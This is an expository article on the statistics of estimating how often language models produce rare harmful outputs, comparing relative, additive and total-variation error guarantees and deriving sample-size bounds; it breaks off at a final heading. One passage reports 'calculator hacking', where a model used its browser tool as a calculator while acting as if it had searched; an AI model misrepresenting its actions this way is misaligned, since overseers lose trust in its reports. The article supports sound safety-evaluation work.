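# Relative and total-variation error in estimates of how often a model produces rare harmful outputs

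## The harm rate and two ways to be accurate about it

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at most settings it draws each token at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The same question can therefore get a refusal on one run and dangerous instructions on the next. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which makes the dangerous answer rare without making it impossible, and popular services handle billions of queries a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the basic arithmetic: at one harmful output per million responses, a service with a million queries a day produces one such output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.)

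Evaluators can almost never compute a rate like this exactly, so they estimate it and need to state how far off the estimate may be. They can bound the error as a fraction of the true rate, or they can bound the distance between the distribution the samples came from and the distribution they care about. Either bound may be a small number such as 0.001. The difference between the two kinds of bound seldom matters for common events, but it matters a great deal for an event with probability 0.00001.

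### What the rate is a rate of

The harm rate, p, is the probability that a response, drawn from a stated distribution of prompts and a stated decoding procedure, counts as harmful. In symbols, let D be the distribution of prompts, M(x) the distribution of responses to prompt x under the chosen decoding settings, and h the grader, meaning the model, program or person that labels a response harmful (1) or not (0). Then

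p = E over x ~ D of Pr over y ~ M(x) [ h(x, y) = 1 ].

Changing any of the three ingredients can change p, and the grader is the easiest to forget. Angell and colleagues use a grader that scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would either raise the same model's harm rate or leave it unchanged.

The randomness in p can come from the prompts, the decoding, or both. If the evaluator fixes a single prompt, it comes only from the decoding. Angell and colleagues gave five open-weight models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models ought to refuse. They ran each request once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and 10,000 times at temperature 1, which samples from the model's own probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests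 with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 samples. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. These are percentages of requests rather than responses, so they are not harm rates, and with 10,000 samples per request even a very good grader will mislabel some harmless responses as harmful. Still, they are strong evidence that many single-prompt harm rates are above zero even when the greedy answer is harmless.

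Decoding settings matter in smaller experiments too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model, got different labels (refuse, partial or comply) across seeds. At temperature 0, where greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, the figure was still 4.9% to 12.0%. Larsen attributes these changes to floating-point arithmetic and grader noise, with grader noise accounting for at least 9 of the 81 changes in one model. The rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers were less coherent. A rate measured at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

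All the randomness can also come from the prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small transformers at temperature 0, so each prompt has exactly one next token. Wu and Hilton draw prompts from eight formally defined distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random Spanish tokens, and estimate how often the model outputs a particular target token. The target probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To establish them, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) for each distribution and model, yet a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in a sample of that size. They acknowledge that a single token is a poor stand-in for harm, but the setting isolates the randomness that comes from the prompts.

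In deployment both sources are present. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the one-prompt rate the elicitation probability and let it vary with the prompt. The harm rate p over a distribution of prompts is then the average elicitation probability. They also define two quantities that p alone doesn't determine. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability, and the aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when each prompt is answered once. If 1,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.001, p and the worst-query risk are both 0.001, and the aggregate risk is about 63%. If one of the 1,000 prompts always produces harm and the rest never do, p is still 0.001, but the worst-query risk is 1 and the aggregate risk is 100%.

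### One prompt against many

A one-prompt rate can be very different from a rate over prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 responds harmfully to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes with probability 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly once in a million tries. They then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of the request with no adversarial intent. The riskiest, a question about how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread", had an estimated rate of 0.19, about 200,000 times the rate for the original request.

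Phi-4's harm rate on this topic depends on how often people use each wording. If all 26 wordings are equally likely, the rate is at least 0.19/26, or about 0.007, even if the other 24 paraphrases never produce harm. If the risky wording makes up one query in a million and the original wording makes up the rest, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, barely above the rate for the original alone. These two rates differ by a factor of more than 6,000, even though the model and the grader are the same.

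The figure of 0.19 may be too high, since it is the largest of 25 estimates and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. But Angell and colleagues also checked their riskiest paraphrases by ordinary sampling, and harmful answers appeared in fewer samples, in line with the estimates.

### Additive and relative error

Suppose the evaluator has settled on the prompts, the decoding and the grader, so that p is a definite number, and has an estimate p̂ of it. The additive error is the absolute difference |p̂ − p|, whatever the size of p. The relative error is that difference as a fraction of the truth, |p̂ − p| / p. Relative error at most ε means that

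(1 − ε)p ≤ p̂ ≤ (1 + ε)p.

Random samples can be unrepresentative, so the guarantee also needs a failure probability δ, the chance over the random draws that the estimate lands outside the stated range. With p = 10⁻⁵, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the evaluator's procedure gives an estimate between 0.000005 and 0.000015 at least 95% of the time. An additive error of 0.001 with the same δ allows any estimate from 0 to 0.00101.

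A relative guarantee rules out an estimate of zero only if ε is below 1. Estimates of 0 and 2p both have a relative error of exactly 1, although most people would regard "twice the true rate" as a much milder mistake than "it never happens". Stating the guarantee as a factor avoids this problem. For example, *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) requires the estimate to lie between p/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)p, which excludes zero for every ε. The two conventions hardly differ at ε = 0.1, where the lower limits are 0.9p and about 0.91p, but at ε = 1 the lower limits are 0 and p/2.

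The choice of error measure also affects how researchers compare methods. Wu and Hilton rejected squared error for small probabilities. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the squared error is only about 10⁻²⁰, although the estimate is too high by a factor of 10⁹⁰. They instead score an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of p to q and is 0 for a perfect estimate. In the same example, the score is about 206. This score penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety work. An estimate 100 times too low scores about 94, and one 100 times too high scores about 3.6. Jones and colleagues report both absolute error and error in the logarithm, because the first shows mistakes about large probabilities and the second shows mistakes about small ones.

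### Total variation distance

Additive and relative error compare two numbers. Total variation (TV) distance compares two whole distributions. Let P be the distribution of responses the evaluator cares about, and Q the distribution that the available sampler actually produces. Q might come from a compressed copy of the model, or from an algorithm that only approaches P in the limit. The TV distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any single event:

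TV(P, Q) = max over events A of ( P(A) − Q(A) ).

An event here is any set of outcomes, such as "the response is in French" or "the grader labels the response harmful". The distance always lies between 0 and 1. There is an equivalent formula that avoids the search over events:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|, summed over all outcomes w.

The largest gap between P and Q on any event equals half the sum of their absolute differences over all outcomes. The gap is largest on the set of outcomes to which P gives more probability than Q, because adding any other outcome cannot widen it and removing one would shrink it. Both distributions sum to 1, so P's total excess on this set equals its total shortfall everywhere else. The sum of absolute differences counts both the excess and the shortfall, so it is twice the largest gap.

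Suppose that P gives refusals, partial answers and full compliance the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and that Q gives them 0.92, 0.08 and 0. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so the total-variation distance, which is half their sum, is 0.02. The event with the largest gap is "anything but a refusal", which has probability 0.10 under P and 0.08 under Q. The distance is only 0.02 even though Q gives full compliance zero probability.

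Bhattacharyya and colleagues mention another interpretation of the TV distance, which is often the most intuitive. It is the smallest probability that an outcome drawn from P differs from one drawn from Q, across all ways of drawing the two jointly. If the distance is 0.001, the draws can be paired so that they match 999 times in 1,000.

If prompts are also random, P and Q are distributions over prompt-response pairs. If the prompt distribution is the same under both, the distance between P and Q is the average, over prompts, of the distance between their response distributions. A sampler can therefore be exactly right on 999 prompts in 1,000 and arbitrarily wrong on the other, and the overall distance will still be at most 0.001.

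There are too many possible responses to compute the distance by evaluating the sum directly, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that exact computation is intractable in general even when the coordinates are independent under both P and Q. An additive approximation is much easier if one can sample from both distributions and evaluate the probability of any given outcome, because the distance is also the average of max(0, 1 − Q(w)/P(w)) over draws w from P. Someone who can read a language model's token probabilities can usually do both.

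The property that matters most for harm rates takes two lines to prove. Suppose TV(P, Q) ≤ η, and let A be any event.

- P(A) − Q(A) ≤ η, because η bounds the largest such difference.
- Q(A) − P(A) = P(not A) − Q(not A) ≤ η, for the same reason applied to the opposite event.

So |P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ η for every event A. When A is the event that the grader labels the response harmful, the sampler's harm rate differs from the true harm rate by at most η. This bound on additive error does not depend on p.

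### An algorithm that returns a number and one that returns samples

Theoretical computer science has a standard name for an algorithm that efficiently meets each kind of guarantee. *Sampling from the Hardcore Model on Random Regular Bipartite Graphs* (Kocurek, Oveis Gharan and Tjowasi, 2026) defines both kinds of algorithm for a finite set of weighted outcomes with total weight Z. If we give each harmful response a weight equal to its probability and every other response a weight of zero, Z equals the harm rate p.

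A fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) for a quantity Z takes a chosen ε and δ and outputs a number that lies between (1 − ε)Z and (1 + ε)Z with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time must be polynomial in the input size, 1/ε and log(1/δ). For a language model, the input size would include the lengths of the prompt and the longest permitted response. Direct sampling, or drawing responses from the model and counting the harmful ones, is not an FPRAS in general, because the number of samples it needs grows as the harm rate p shrinks.

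An approximate sampler (FPAUS, for fully polynomial almost-uniform sampler) takes a chosen η and outputs a random response whose distribution is within TV distance η of the target, in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/η). To estimate a rate, an evaluator must still draw many responses and count the harmful ones, which adds statistical error to the error η allows.

The sampler's running time depends on η through log(1/η), which only triples when η falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹. A sampler that meets the definition can therefore often reach an η far smaller than the rate in question in a practical running time. A compressed copy of a model, however, is a fixed distance from the original, with no parameter that can be adjusted to reduce it.

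For a large class of problems called self-reducible, an algorithm of either type can be turned into one of the other by a construction related to splitting rare events into more common ones, but their outputs are still not interchangeable. Goldberg and Guo (2017), in *The complexity of approximating complex-valued Ising and Tutte partition functions*, make the same distinction for classical simulation of quantum computers, where "strong" simulation means computing the probability of a given output and "weak" simulation means producing outputs with roughly the right distribution. They measure the accuracy of strong simulation by a multiplicative factor and describe TV distance as the usual measure for sampling.

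### Ratios imply total variation, but not the reverse

Suppose that for every single outcome w the probabilities P(w) and Q(w) are within a factor K of each other, so that P(w)/K ≤ Q(w) ≤ K·P(w). Then the TV distance is at most K − 1:

- Wherever Q(w) exceeds P(w), the excess is at most (K − 1)P(w).
- The TV distance is the sum of these excesses, and the P(w) sum to at most 1, so the total is at most K − 1.

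With K = 1.1, for example, the distance is at most 0.1. (Counting P's excess over Q instead gives the slightly better bound 1 − 1/K, which stays below 1 however large K is.) Summing the ratio condition over all harmful responses also shows that the two harm rates are within a factor K of each other, however rare the harm is.

Closeness in TV distance gives no such protection, as a counterexample from Goldberg and Guo shows. Let P be the distribution of n fair coin flips, so that every string of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Let Q be the same for the first n − 1 bits. If those bits are all 0, the last bit under Q is always 1; otherwise it is another fair coin flip. The two distributions differ only on the all-0 string, which has probability zero under Q, and the string of n − 1 zeros followed by a 1, which is twice as likely under Q as under P. Each of these probabilities differs by 2⁻ⁿ, so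 the TV distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is also 2⁻ⁿ. This distance shrinks exponentially as n grows, but the ratio of P to Q at the all-0 string is infinite for every n.

If each string is a response and n = 17, there are 131,072 possible responses, and the TV distance is very small, about 0.0000076. If the all-0 string is the only harmful response, the true harm rate is also about 0.0000076, but an evaluator who samples from Q will never see a harmful response. If the only harmful response is instead the other affected string, Q produces it at twice the true rate. The TV distance is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

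### A rate of 10⁻⁵ and a distance of 10⁻³

Suppose a model's true harm rate is p = 10⁻⁵, or one harmful response in 100,000, and a sampler is within TV distance η = 10⁻³ of the model. By the event bound, the sampler's harm rate is between p − η and p + η. Since a probability can't be negative, the range is 0 to 0.00101.

A sampler can reach either end of this range. If it replaces every harmful response with a refusal and otherwise copies the model, its harm rate is 0, and it has moved only 0.00001 of probability, a hundredth of η. To reach the upper end, the sampler copies the model except on 1 in 1,000 of all prompts, chosen from those on which the model is always safe, and answers these harmfully every time. Its distance from the model is then exactly 0.001, and its harm rate is 0.00101, which is 101 times the model's rate.

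A million responses from the model itself would contain about 10 harmful ones. A million from the sampler could contain none, or about 1,010, and the sampler would still meet its guarantee. Drawing a billion from the sampler would measure its rate more precisely but would not narrow the possible gap between that rate and p.

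## Deciding which guarantee the question needs

A range of 0 to 0.00101 is narrow enough to confirm a developer's promise that fewer than 1 response in 100 will be harmful, but it is almost useless for estimating how many harmful responses to expect next month. The evaluator should therefore work out which errors would change the decision before choosing a method.

### Clearing a fixed threshold

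If a release rule requires the harm rate p to be below a threshold T, the evaluator needs only an upper bound U on p that is below T, from a procedure whose bound is less than p with probability at most δ. The rule is met whether p is just under U or a million times smaller.

Both guarantees give an upper bound on the true rate p. If the estimate is p̂, relative error ε gives p ≤ p̂/(1 − ε), and additive error η gives p ≤ p̂ + η. The additive guarantee is often good enough, because η has to be small compared with the threshold T, not with p. With T = 0.01 and η = 0.001, any estimate below 0.009 establishes that p is below T, even if the true rate is one in a billion. With T = 0.0001 and the same η, no estimate can establish this, since p could be as high as 0.001 even when the estimate is zero.

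The threshold T may come from a tolerated number of incidents. A developer who accepts an average of five incidents in 10 million responses needs T = 5 × 10⁻⁷. If usage grows tenfold, T has to fall to 5 × 10⁻⁸ to keep the average at five.

A failed search for harmful responses doesn't show that p is below a threshold. Jones and colleagues point out that methods that optimize for a rare behavior can miss it altogether, and can also find instances too rare to come up in practice. Such a search therefore doesn't estimate p, whether or not it finds a harmful response.

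One published prediction is an upper bound. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a newer model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 0.003%. Their audit of real traffic found none. A new behavior at 0.002% would be consistent with the hypothesis but still occur about 20 times in a million replies.

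### Forecasting the number of incidents

If a model produces a harmful output with probability p, the expected number of harmful outputs in N responses is Np. Forecasting this number means multiplying an estimate of p by N, which leaves the relative error unchanged but multiplies the additive error by N. With N = 1,000,000 and p = 10⁻⁶, the expected number is one. An estimate within a factor of 2 of p gives a forecast between 0.5 and 2, while an estimate within 0.001 of p could give any forecast from 0 to 1,001.

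An expected count of one doesn't mean that an incident is certain. The 63% chance of at least one, mentioned earlier for these numbers, assumes that the responses are independent:

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np) = 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%.

The chance of exactly one incident is about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. For this example, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one by Np, which gives 1. This approximation is accurate only when Np is far below 1. At Np = 0.01, the exact chance is 0.00995. Errors in p also cause errors in this probability. In the example, halving the rate lowers the chance of at least one incident to 39%, and doubling it raises the chance to 86%.

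If harmful responses cluster, their expected count is still Np, but the chance of at least one is no longer 63%. Suppose they come in bursts of 100, perhaps because a risky prompt spreads among users. An average of one harmful response per million then means one burst per 100 million responses, so a given million has only about a 1% chance of containing any harmful responses.

A guarantee can also be stricter than a forecast needs. When the expected count is 1, the actual count has a standard deviation of about 1, so there is little point in knowing p to within 1%. When the expected count is 10,000, the standard deviation is about 100, and a 5% error in p would be the larger source of uncertainty.

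An additive guarantee can support a forecast if η is small enough. With η = 10⁻⁸, the forecast for a million responses is off by at most 0.01 incidents. Because this η is 1% of p, the guarantee is in effect a relative one.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A has a harm rate of 10⁻⁵ and model B has a rate of 10⁻⁴. An additive error of 10⁻³ in each estimate could make either model look worse. If each estimate is instead within a factor K of the truth, the ratio of the estimates is within a factor K² of the true ratio. The true ratio here is 10, so with K = 2 the estimated ratio lies between 2.5 and 40, and B is sure to look worse.

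The evaluator doesn't know the true ratio, however, and can conclude that B is worse only if the estimated ratio exceeds K² = 4. The estimated ratio is guaranteed to exceed 4 only if the true ratio exceeds 16. Comparing models therefore requires tighter estimates than forecasting does, unless the two errors are linked. For example, if the same flaw halves both estimates, their ratio is still right.

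The evaluator also has to decide which quantity to compare. Angell and colleagues found that, with few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer StrongREJECT requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B did. The order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

A reversal like this can happen even if every estimate is exact. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output on one prompt in ten and no chance on the rest, while model B has a 0.05% chance on every prompt. B's harm rate is half of A's (0.0005 against 0.001). But if someone tries each prompt 10,000 times, A produces at least one harmful output on about 10% of prompts, and B does on more than 99%.

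### Harms nobody has named

The tasks so far assume that the evaluator has a grader for the harm, but sometimes nobody has thought of the harm yet. Williams and colleagues use the name "calculator hacking" for a behavior that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. An estimate of how often a model gives weapons advice, even one with a relative-error guarantee, would not detect calculator hacking.

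A total-variation (TV) bound holds for every event at once, including events defined after the responses were collected. If the evaluator has stored responses from a sampler within TV distance η of the model, a new grader can score them, and the rate it finds will be within η of the model's rate, apart from sampling error. This is the main advantage of the TV guarantee. Its weakness is that the sampler may never produce a harm that the model produces at a rate below η.

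Even a perfect sampler helps only with harms that appear in the samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance is about 10%.)

An evaluator can try to estimate the total probability of all the kinds of failure that have not yet appeared, which statisticians call the missing mass. The usual estimate, Good–Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If three kinds of failure appear once each in 10,000 responses, the estimated chance that the next response shows a new kind is 0.0003. Earlier work bounded the additive error of this estimate, but Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator can guarantee small relative error for every distribution,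 however large the sample.

Mossel and Ohannessian's proof uses outcomes that come in pairs, with each pair half as likely as the one before. Within each pair, one outcome has a quarter of the probability and the other has three quarters, but which is which is unknown. Suppose the sample contains every outcome up to the first member of some pair and nothing beyond it. If the unseen second member is the likelier one, the missing mass is 7/5 of what it would be otherwise. The sample is the same in both cases, so any estimator gives the same answer and must be wrong in at least one of them. They show that this situation has a probability of at least 0.0002 at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

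That probability is small, so the theorem shows that a relative guarantee needs some assumption about the distribution, not that estimates of the missing mass are usually bad. Good–Turing achieves relative accuracy when the probabilities of successively rarer outcomes fall off slowly, as in a power law, but an evaluator would have to argue that a model's failures follow such a pattern.

### Relative error above a floor

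A relative guarantee for a named harm also runs into trouble as p approaches zero. If the guarantee held at every rate with ε below 1, an estimate of zero would prove that p is exactly zero, and no finite number of samples can distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The same problem arises in computational geometry when the task is to estimate what fraction of a set of points lies in a given region. Har-Peled and Sharir (2009), in *Relative (p, ε)-Approximations in Geometry*, note that relative accuracy for every region would require detecting without error whether a region is empty. They therefore study a mixed guarantee with a floor, here written p₀:

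- If p ≥ p₀, then (1 − ε)p ≤ p̂ ≤ (1 + ε)p.
- If p < p₀, then p̂ is within εp₀ of p.

If p is below the floor, the evaluator usually reports only that p is less than p₀. Suppose p₀ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.2. An estimate above 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ means that p is above the floor, so the evaluator can report the estimate with a relative error of at most 20%. An estimate below 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ means that p is below the floor, so the evaluator reports "less than one in a million". If the estimate is between these values, p could be on either side of the floor, but it must be between 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

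This combination suits most safety evaluations. It gives a usable forecast when harm is common enough to matter and an upper bound when it isn't. The developer can set the floor, like a threshold, from the number of incidents it would tolerate.

Har-Peled and Sharir's version covers a whole class of events with one sample, provided the class has a finite VC dimension, which measures how many ways its events can divide up a set of outcomes. The events "the grader's score is at least t", for every cut-off t, form a class with VC dimension 1, so an evaluator could choose the cut-off after seeing the scores and keep the guarantee. The result doesn't extend to harms that nobody has named, because that would require covering all possible sets of responses, a class whose VC dimension is far too high.

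An additive error of εp₀ for every event in the class would also satisfy both conditions, but Har-Peled and Sharir point out that the standard sample size for it is larger by a factor of roughly 1/p₀. It needs so many more samples because the error must be just as small for an event with probability one half, where sampling noise is greatest. *Carnival of Samplings* (2009) adds that relative error is smaller for more common events. Up to constants, a sample that gives relative error ε at probability p₀ gives ε/√i at probability ip₀. For example, if the error is 50% at 10⁻⁵, it would be about 5% at 10⁻³.

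### Scoring estimators against known rates

Researchers who develop estimators usually test them on events whose rates they already know from much larger samples. They then need a loss function, which turns the gap between the true rate p and the estimate p̂ into a cost. The main candidates are:

- squared error, (p̂ − p)²
- squared log error, (ln p̂ − ln p)²
- Itakura–Saito loss, the name for Wu and Hilton's score from earlier, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1
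- Shifted-Power Bregman loss, from Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

The last of these is the integral of (t − p)(t + s)^(−α) over t from p to p̂. It adds up the distance from the true rate p at each point between p and the estimate p̂, giving more weight to points near zero when α is positive. The exponent α sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates, and the small shift s keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. To make errors at different rates comparable, Parulekar and Liu multiply each result by p^(α−2). If s is zero, α = 0 gives half the squared error before this multiplication, and α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss.

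The table shows the penalty for three mistakes when p = 10⁻⁵. The values for the Shifted-Power Bregman loss use α = 1.5 and s = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which are among Parulekar and Liu's settings.

| Loss | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Squared log error | 5.30 | 5.30 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.70 | 1.40 | infinite |
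| Shifted-Power Bregman | 2.96 | 2.96 | about 3,377 |

Squared error is the worst choice here because it penalizes an estimate of zero far less than a tenfold overestimate. Squared log error penalizes underestimates and overestimates by the same factor equally, as does the multiplicative error that Williams and colleagues report for their forecasts. Itakura–Saito loss is almost five times as large for a tenfold underestimate as for a tenfold overestimate, which suits threshold decisions, where an underestimate could let an unsafe model through.

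Direct sampling nearly always returns an estimate of zero when p is much smaller than one over the number of samples. The term p/p̂ in the Itakura–Saito loss is then infinite, so a single zero makes the average loss over all events infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by replacing each estimate x with ax^c + b and choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. Parulekar and Liu object that this correction uses the true rates, which nobody would have in deployment.

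Parulekar and Liu's own loss avoids the correction, but the loss for an estimate of zero depends heavily on s. With the settings in the table, it is about 3,377 when the true rate is 10⁻⁵ and about 30 when the true rate is 10⁻⁹. Their rankings of estimators stayed stable, however, when they varied s over four orders of magnitude.

The losses also favor different estimates when an evaluator is unsure of p. Suppose the evidence makes p equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶. The expected squared error and the expected Itakura–Saito loss are both lowest at the mean, 5.05 × 10⁻⁵, which correctly predicts an average of 50.5 incidents in a million responses. The expected squared log error is lowest at 10⁻⁵, which predicts only 10. Wu and Hilton mention that squared log error is not a proper scoring rule (one that rewards reporting one's honest probability), and this underestimate is a practical result.

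Parulekar and Liu say that their loss is proper, and that multiplying by p^(α−2) creates no incentive to misreport because the multiplier doesn't depend on the estimate. That is right if p is a known, fixed number, but squared log error creates no incentive to misreport in that case either. In the example with two possible rates, their loss with α = 1.5 and a negligible shift is also lowest at an estimate of 10⁻⁵. With α = 2, the multiplier is 1 and the incentive to misreport disappears.

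Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. At α = 3, a tenfold underestimate is penalized 100 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. The choice of α can change which method looks best. In their tests on small transformers, raising α from 1.5 to 2 put a method that tends to overestimate ahead of a less biased one.

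## How many samples direct testing needs

The number of responses the evaluator has to collect depends largely on the choice of guarantee. In the ideal case, every response is an independent draw from the model under test and the grader makes no mistakes. The evaluator draws n responses, counts S harmful ones and reports p̂ = S/n.

This estimate is right on average, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a given n, the standard deviation is largest when p = ½, so an additive guarantee needs a sample large enough for that case. As a fraction of p, the standard deviation is about 1/√(np) for small p. This fraction grows without limit as the harm gets rarer, so a relative guarantee needs more samples as p shrinks.

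### The additive requirement

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for every p. In the general form that Bhattacharyya and colleagues use, it covers independent random quantities, the i-th of which lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. The probability that their sum is at least t away from its expected value is at most 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²). Harm labels are 0 or 1, so the sum in the denominator is n. An error of η in p̂ is an error of nη in the count, so t = nη and

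Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ η ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nη²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Keeping the error to at most one percentage point (η = 0.01) then requires about 18,400 responses. The number required is proportional to 1/η², so keeping the error to at most 0.001 requires about 1.84 million.

The normal approximation, which treats p̂ as following a bell curve, gives a smaller number, about 9,600 responses if p is one half and about 3,500 if p is 0.1. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Chen, 2019) repeats the main criticism of this approximation, that one never knows how far the actual confidence is from the nominal 95%. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem but requires roughly twice as many samples in the worst case.

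### The relative requirement

For relative error, the usual tool is a Chernoff bound. The derivation starts from the fact that, for any t > 0, the count S is at least (1 + ε)np exactly when e^(tS) is at least e^(t(1 + ε)np). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of e^(tS) divided by e^(t(1 + ε)np). For n independent labels, the expected value is (1 + p(e^t − 1))^n, which is at most exp(np(e^t − 1)). Choosing t = ln(1 + ε) gives

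Pr( S ≥ (1 + ε)np ) ≤ exp( −np[(1 + ε)ln(1 + ε) − ε] ).

For ε up to 1, the expression in square brackets is at least ε²/3. The same method gives an even smaller bound for underestimates, so

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ εp ) ≤ 2 exp(−npε²/3),

and the guarantee holds when

n ≥ 3 ln(2/δ) / (ε²p).

*Probability and Computing*, a standard textbook by Mitzenmacher and Upfal, uses this form for estimation by sampling. The factor 1/p appears because the bound depends on n only through np, the expected number of harmful responses. If the harm is ten times rarer, the evaluator needs ten times as many responses to expect the same number of harmful ones.

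With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁴, the formula gives about 2.8 million responses. Using the exact expression in square brackets instead of ε²/3 lowers this to about 1.96 million.

An evaluator could also use the additive formula to estimate a rate of 10⁻⁴ to within ±20%, by setting η = 0.00002. That would take about 4.6 billion responses, because the required number then grows as 1/p² instead of 1/p.

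### About 96 harmful outputs at any rare rate

The normal approximation for relative error is

n ≈ 1.96² (1 − p) / (ε²p),

where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations that contains 95% of a bell curve on either side of its mean. For ±20% of 10⁻⁴, this is about 960,000 responses, and the expected number of harmful ones among them is 96.

For a precision of ±20%, the evaluator needs to expect about 96 harmful responses, whatever the value of p, as long as p is small. If the evaluator expects m harmful responses, the actual count has a standard deviation of about √m. For m = 96, this is 9.8, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 9.8 = 19.2, which is 20% of 96. The evaluator therefore needs about 9,600 responses in total at p = 0.01, 96 million at one in a million and 96 billion at one in a billion. The expected number of harmful responses needed is about 15 for ±50%, 384 for ±10% and 1,537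 for ±5%, though the approximation is rough at 15.

The Chernoff formula requires 277 harmful responses, while the normal approximation requires 96. A factor of 1.5 in this gap comes from replacing the expression in square brackets with ε²/3, when its value for very small ε is close to ε²/2. The remaining factor of about 1.9 comes from using an exponential bound on the tail of the distribution instead of the tail itself. The normal approximation's lower number is more realistic. *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* (Huber, 2013) uses the exact binomial distribution to calculate how many draws would be enough if p were known. For an estimate within ±10% of p = 0.01 at 95% confidence, the exact calculation gives 37,550 draws, and the normal approximation gives only about 1% more.

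### Why counting cannot avoid the factor 1/p

A better formula for turning counts into estimates would not remove the factor 1/p. Suppose one model has harm rate p and another has a rate just below p/1.5. An estimate with relative error at most 0.2 is at least 0.8p for the first model and less than 0.8p for the second (since 1.2/1.5 = 0.8). Estimates this accurate therefore distinguish the two models, so estimation needs at least as many samples as distinguishing them does.

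The evidence in one response is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two rates. A harmful response is 1.5 times as likely under the higher rate, so it contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.405. A harmless response is almost equally likely under both and contributes about −p/3. If the true rate is p, the average evidence per response is

0.405p − 0.333p ≈ 0.072p.

Almost every response is harmless and therefore says next to nothing about which model produced it.

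The evidence needed in total follows from Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up the evidence response by response and stops when the total is decisive. Among all tests with the same error probabilities, it uses the fewest samples on average. If each of the two possible errors may have probability δ, the average total must be at least (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ), which is 2.65 for δ = 0.05. Dividing by 0.072p gives about 37/p responses, or 370,000 at p = 10⁻⁴. Huber uses this type of argument to prove a looser bound that applies to every method that works for all p up to one half:

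average number of samples ≥ (1 + 2ε)(1 − δ) ln((2 − δ)/δ) / (5ε²p).

For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this is about 24/p.

The bound of 37/p is lower than the normal approximation's 96/p, but both are proportional to 1/p. The bound applies to every method whose only information is a sequence of harm labels on the model's own responses, including methods that decide when to stop as the labels come in. A method can need fewer samples than this only if it uses other information, such as the model's token probabilities or samples from a model that produces the harm more often.

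### Stopping after a fixed number of harmful outputs

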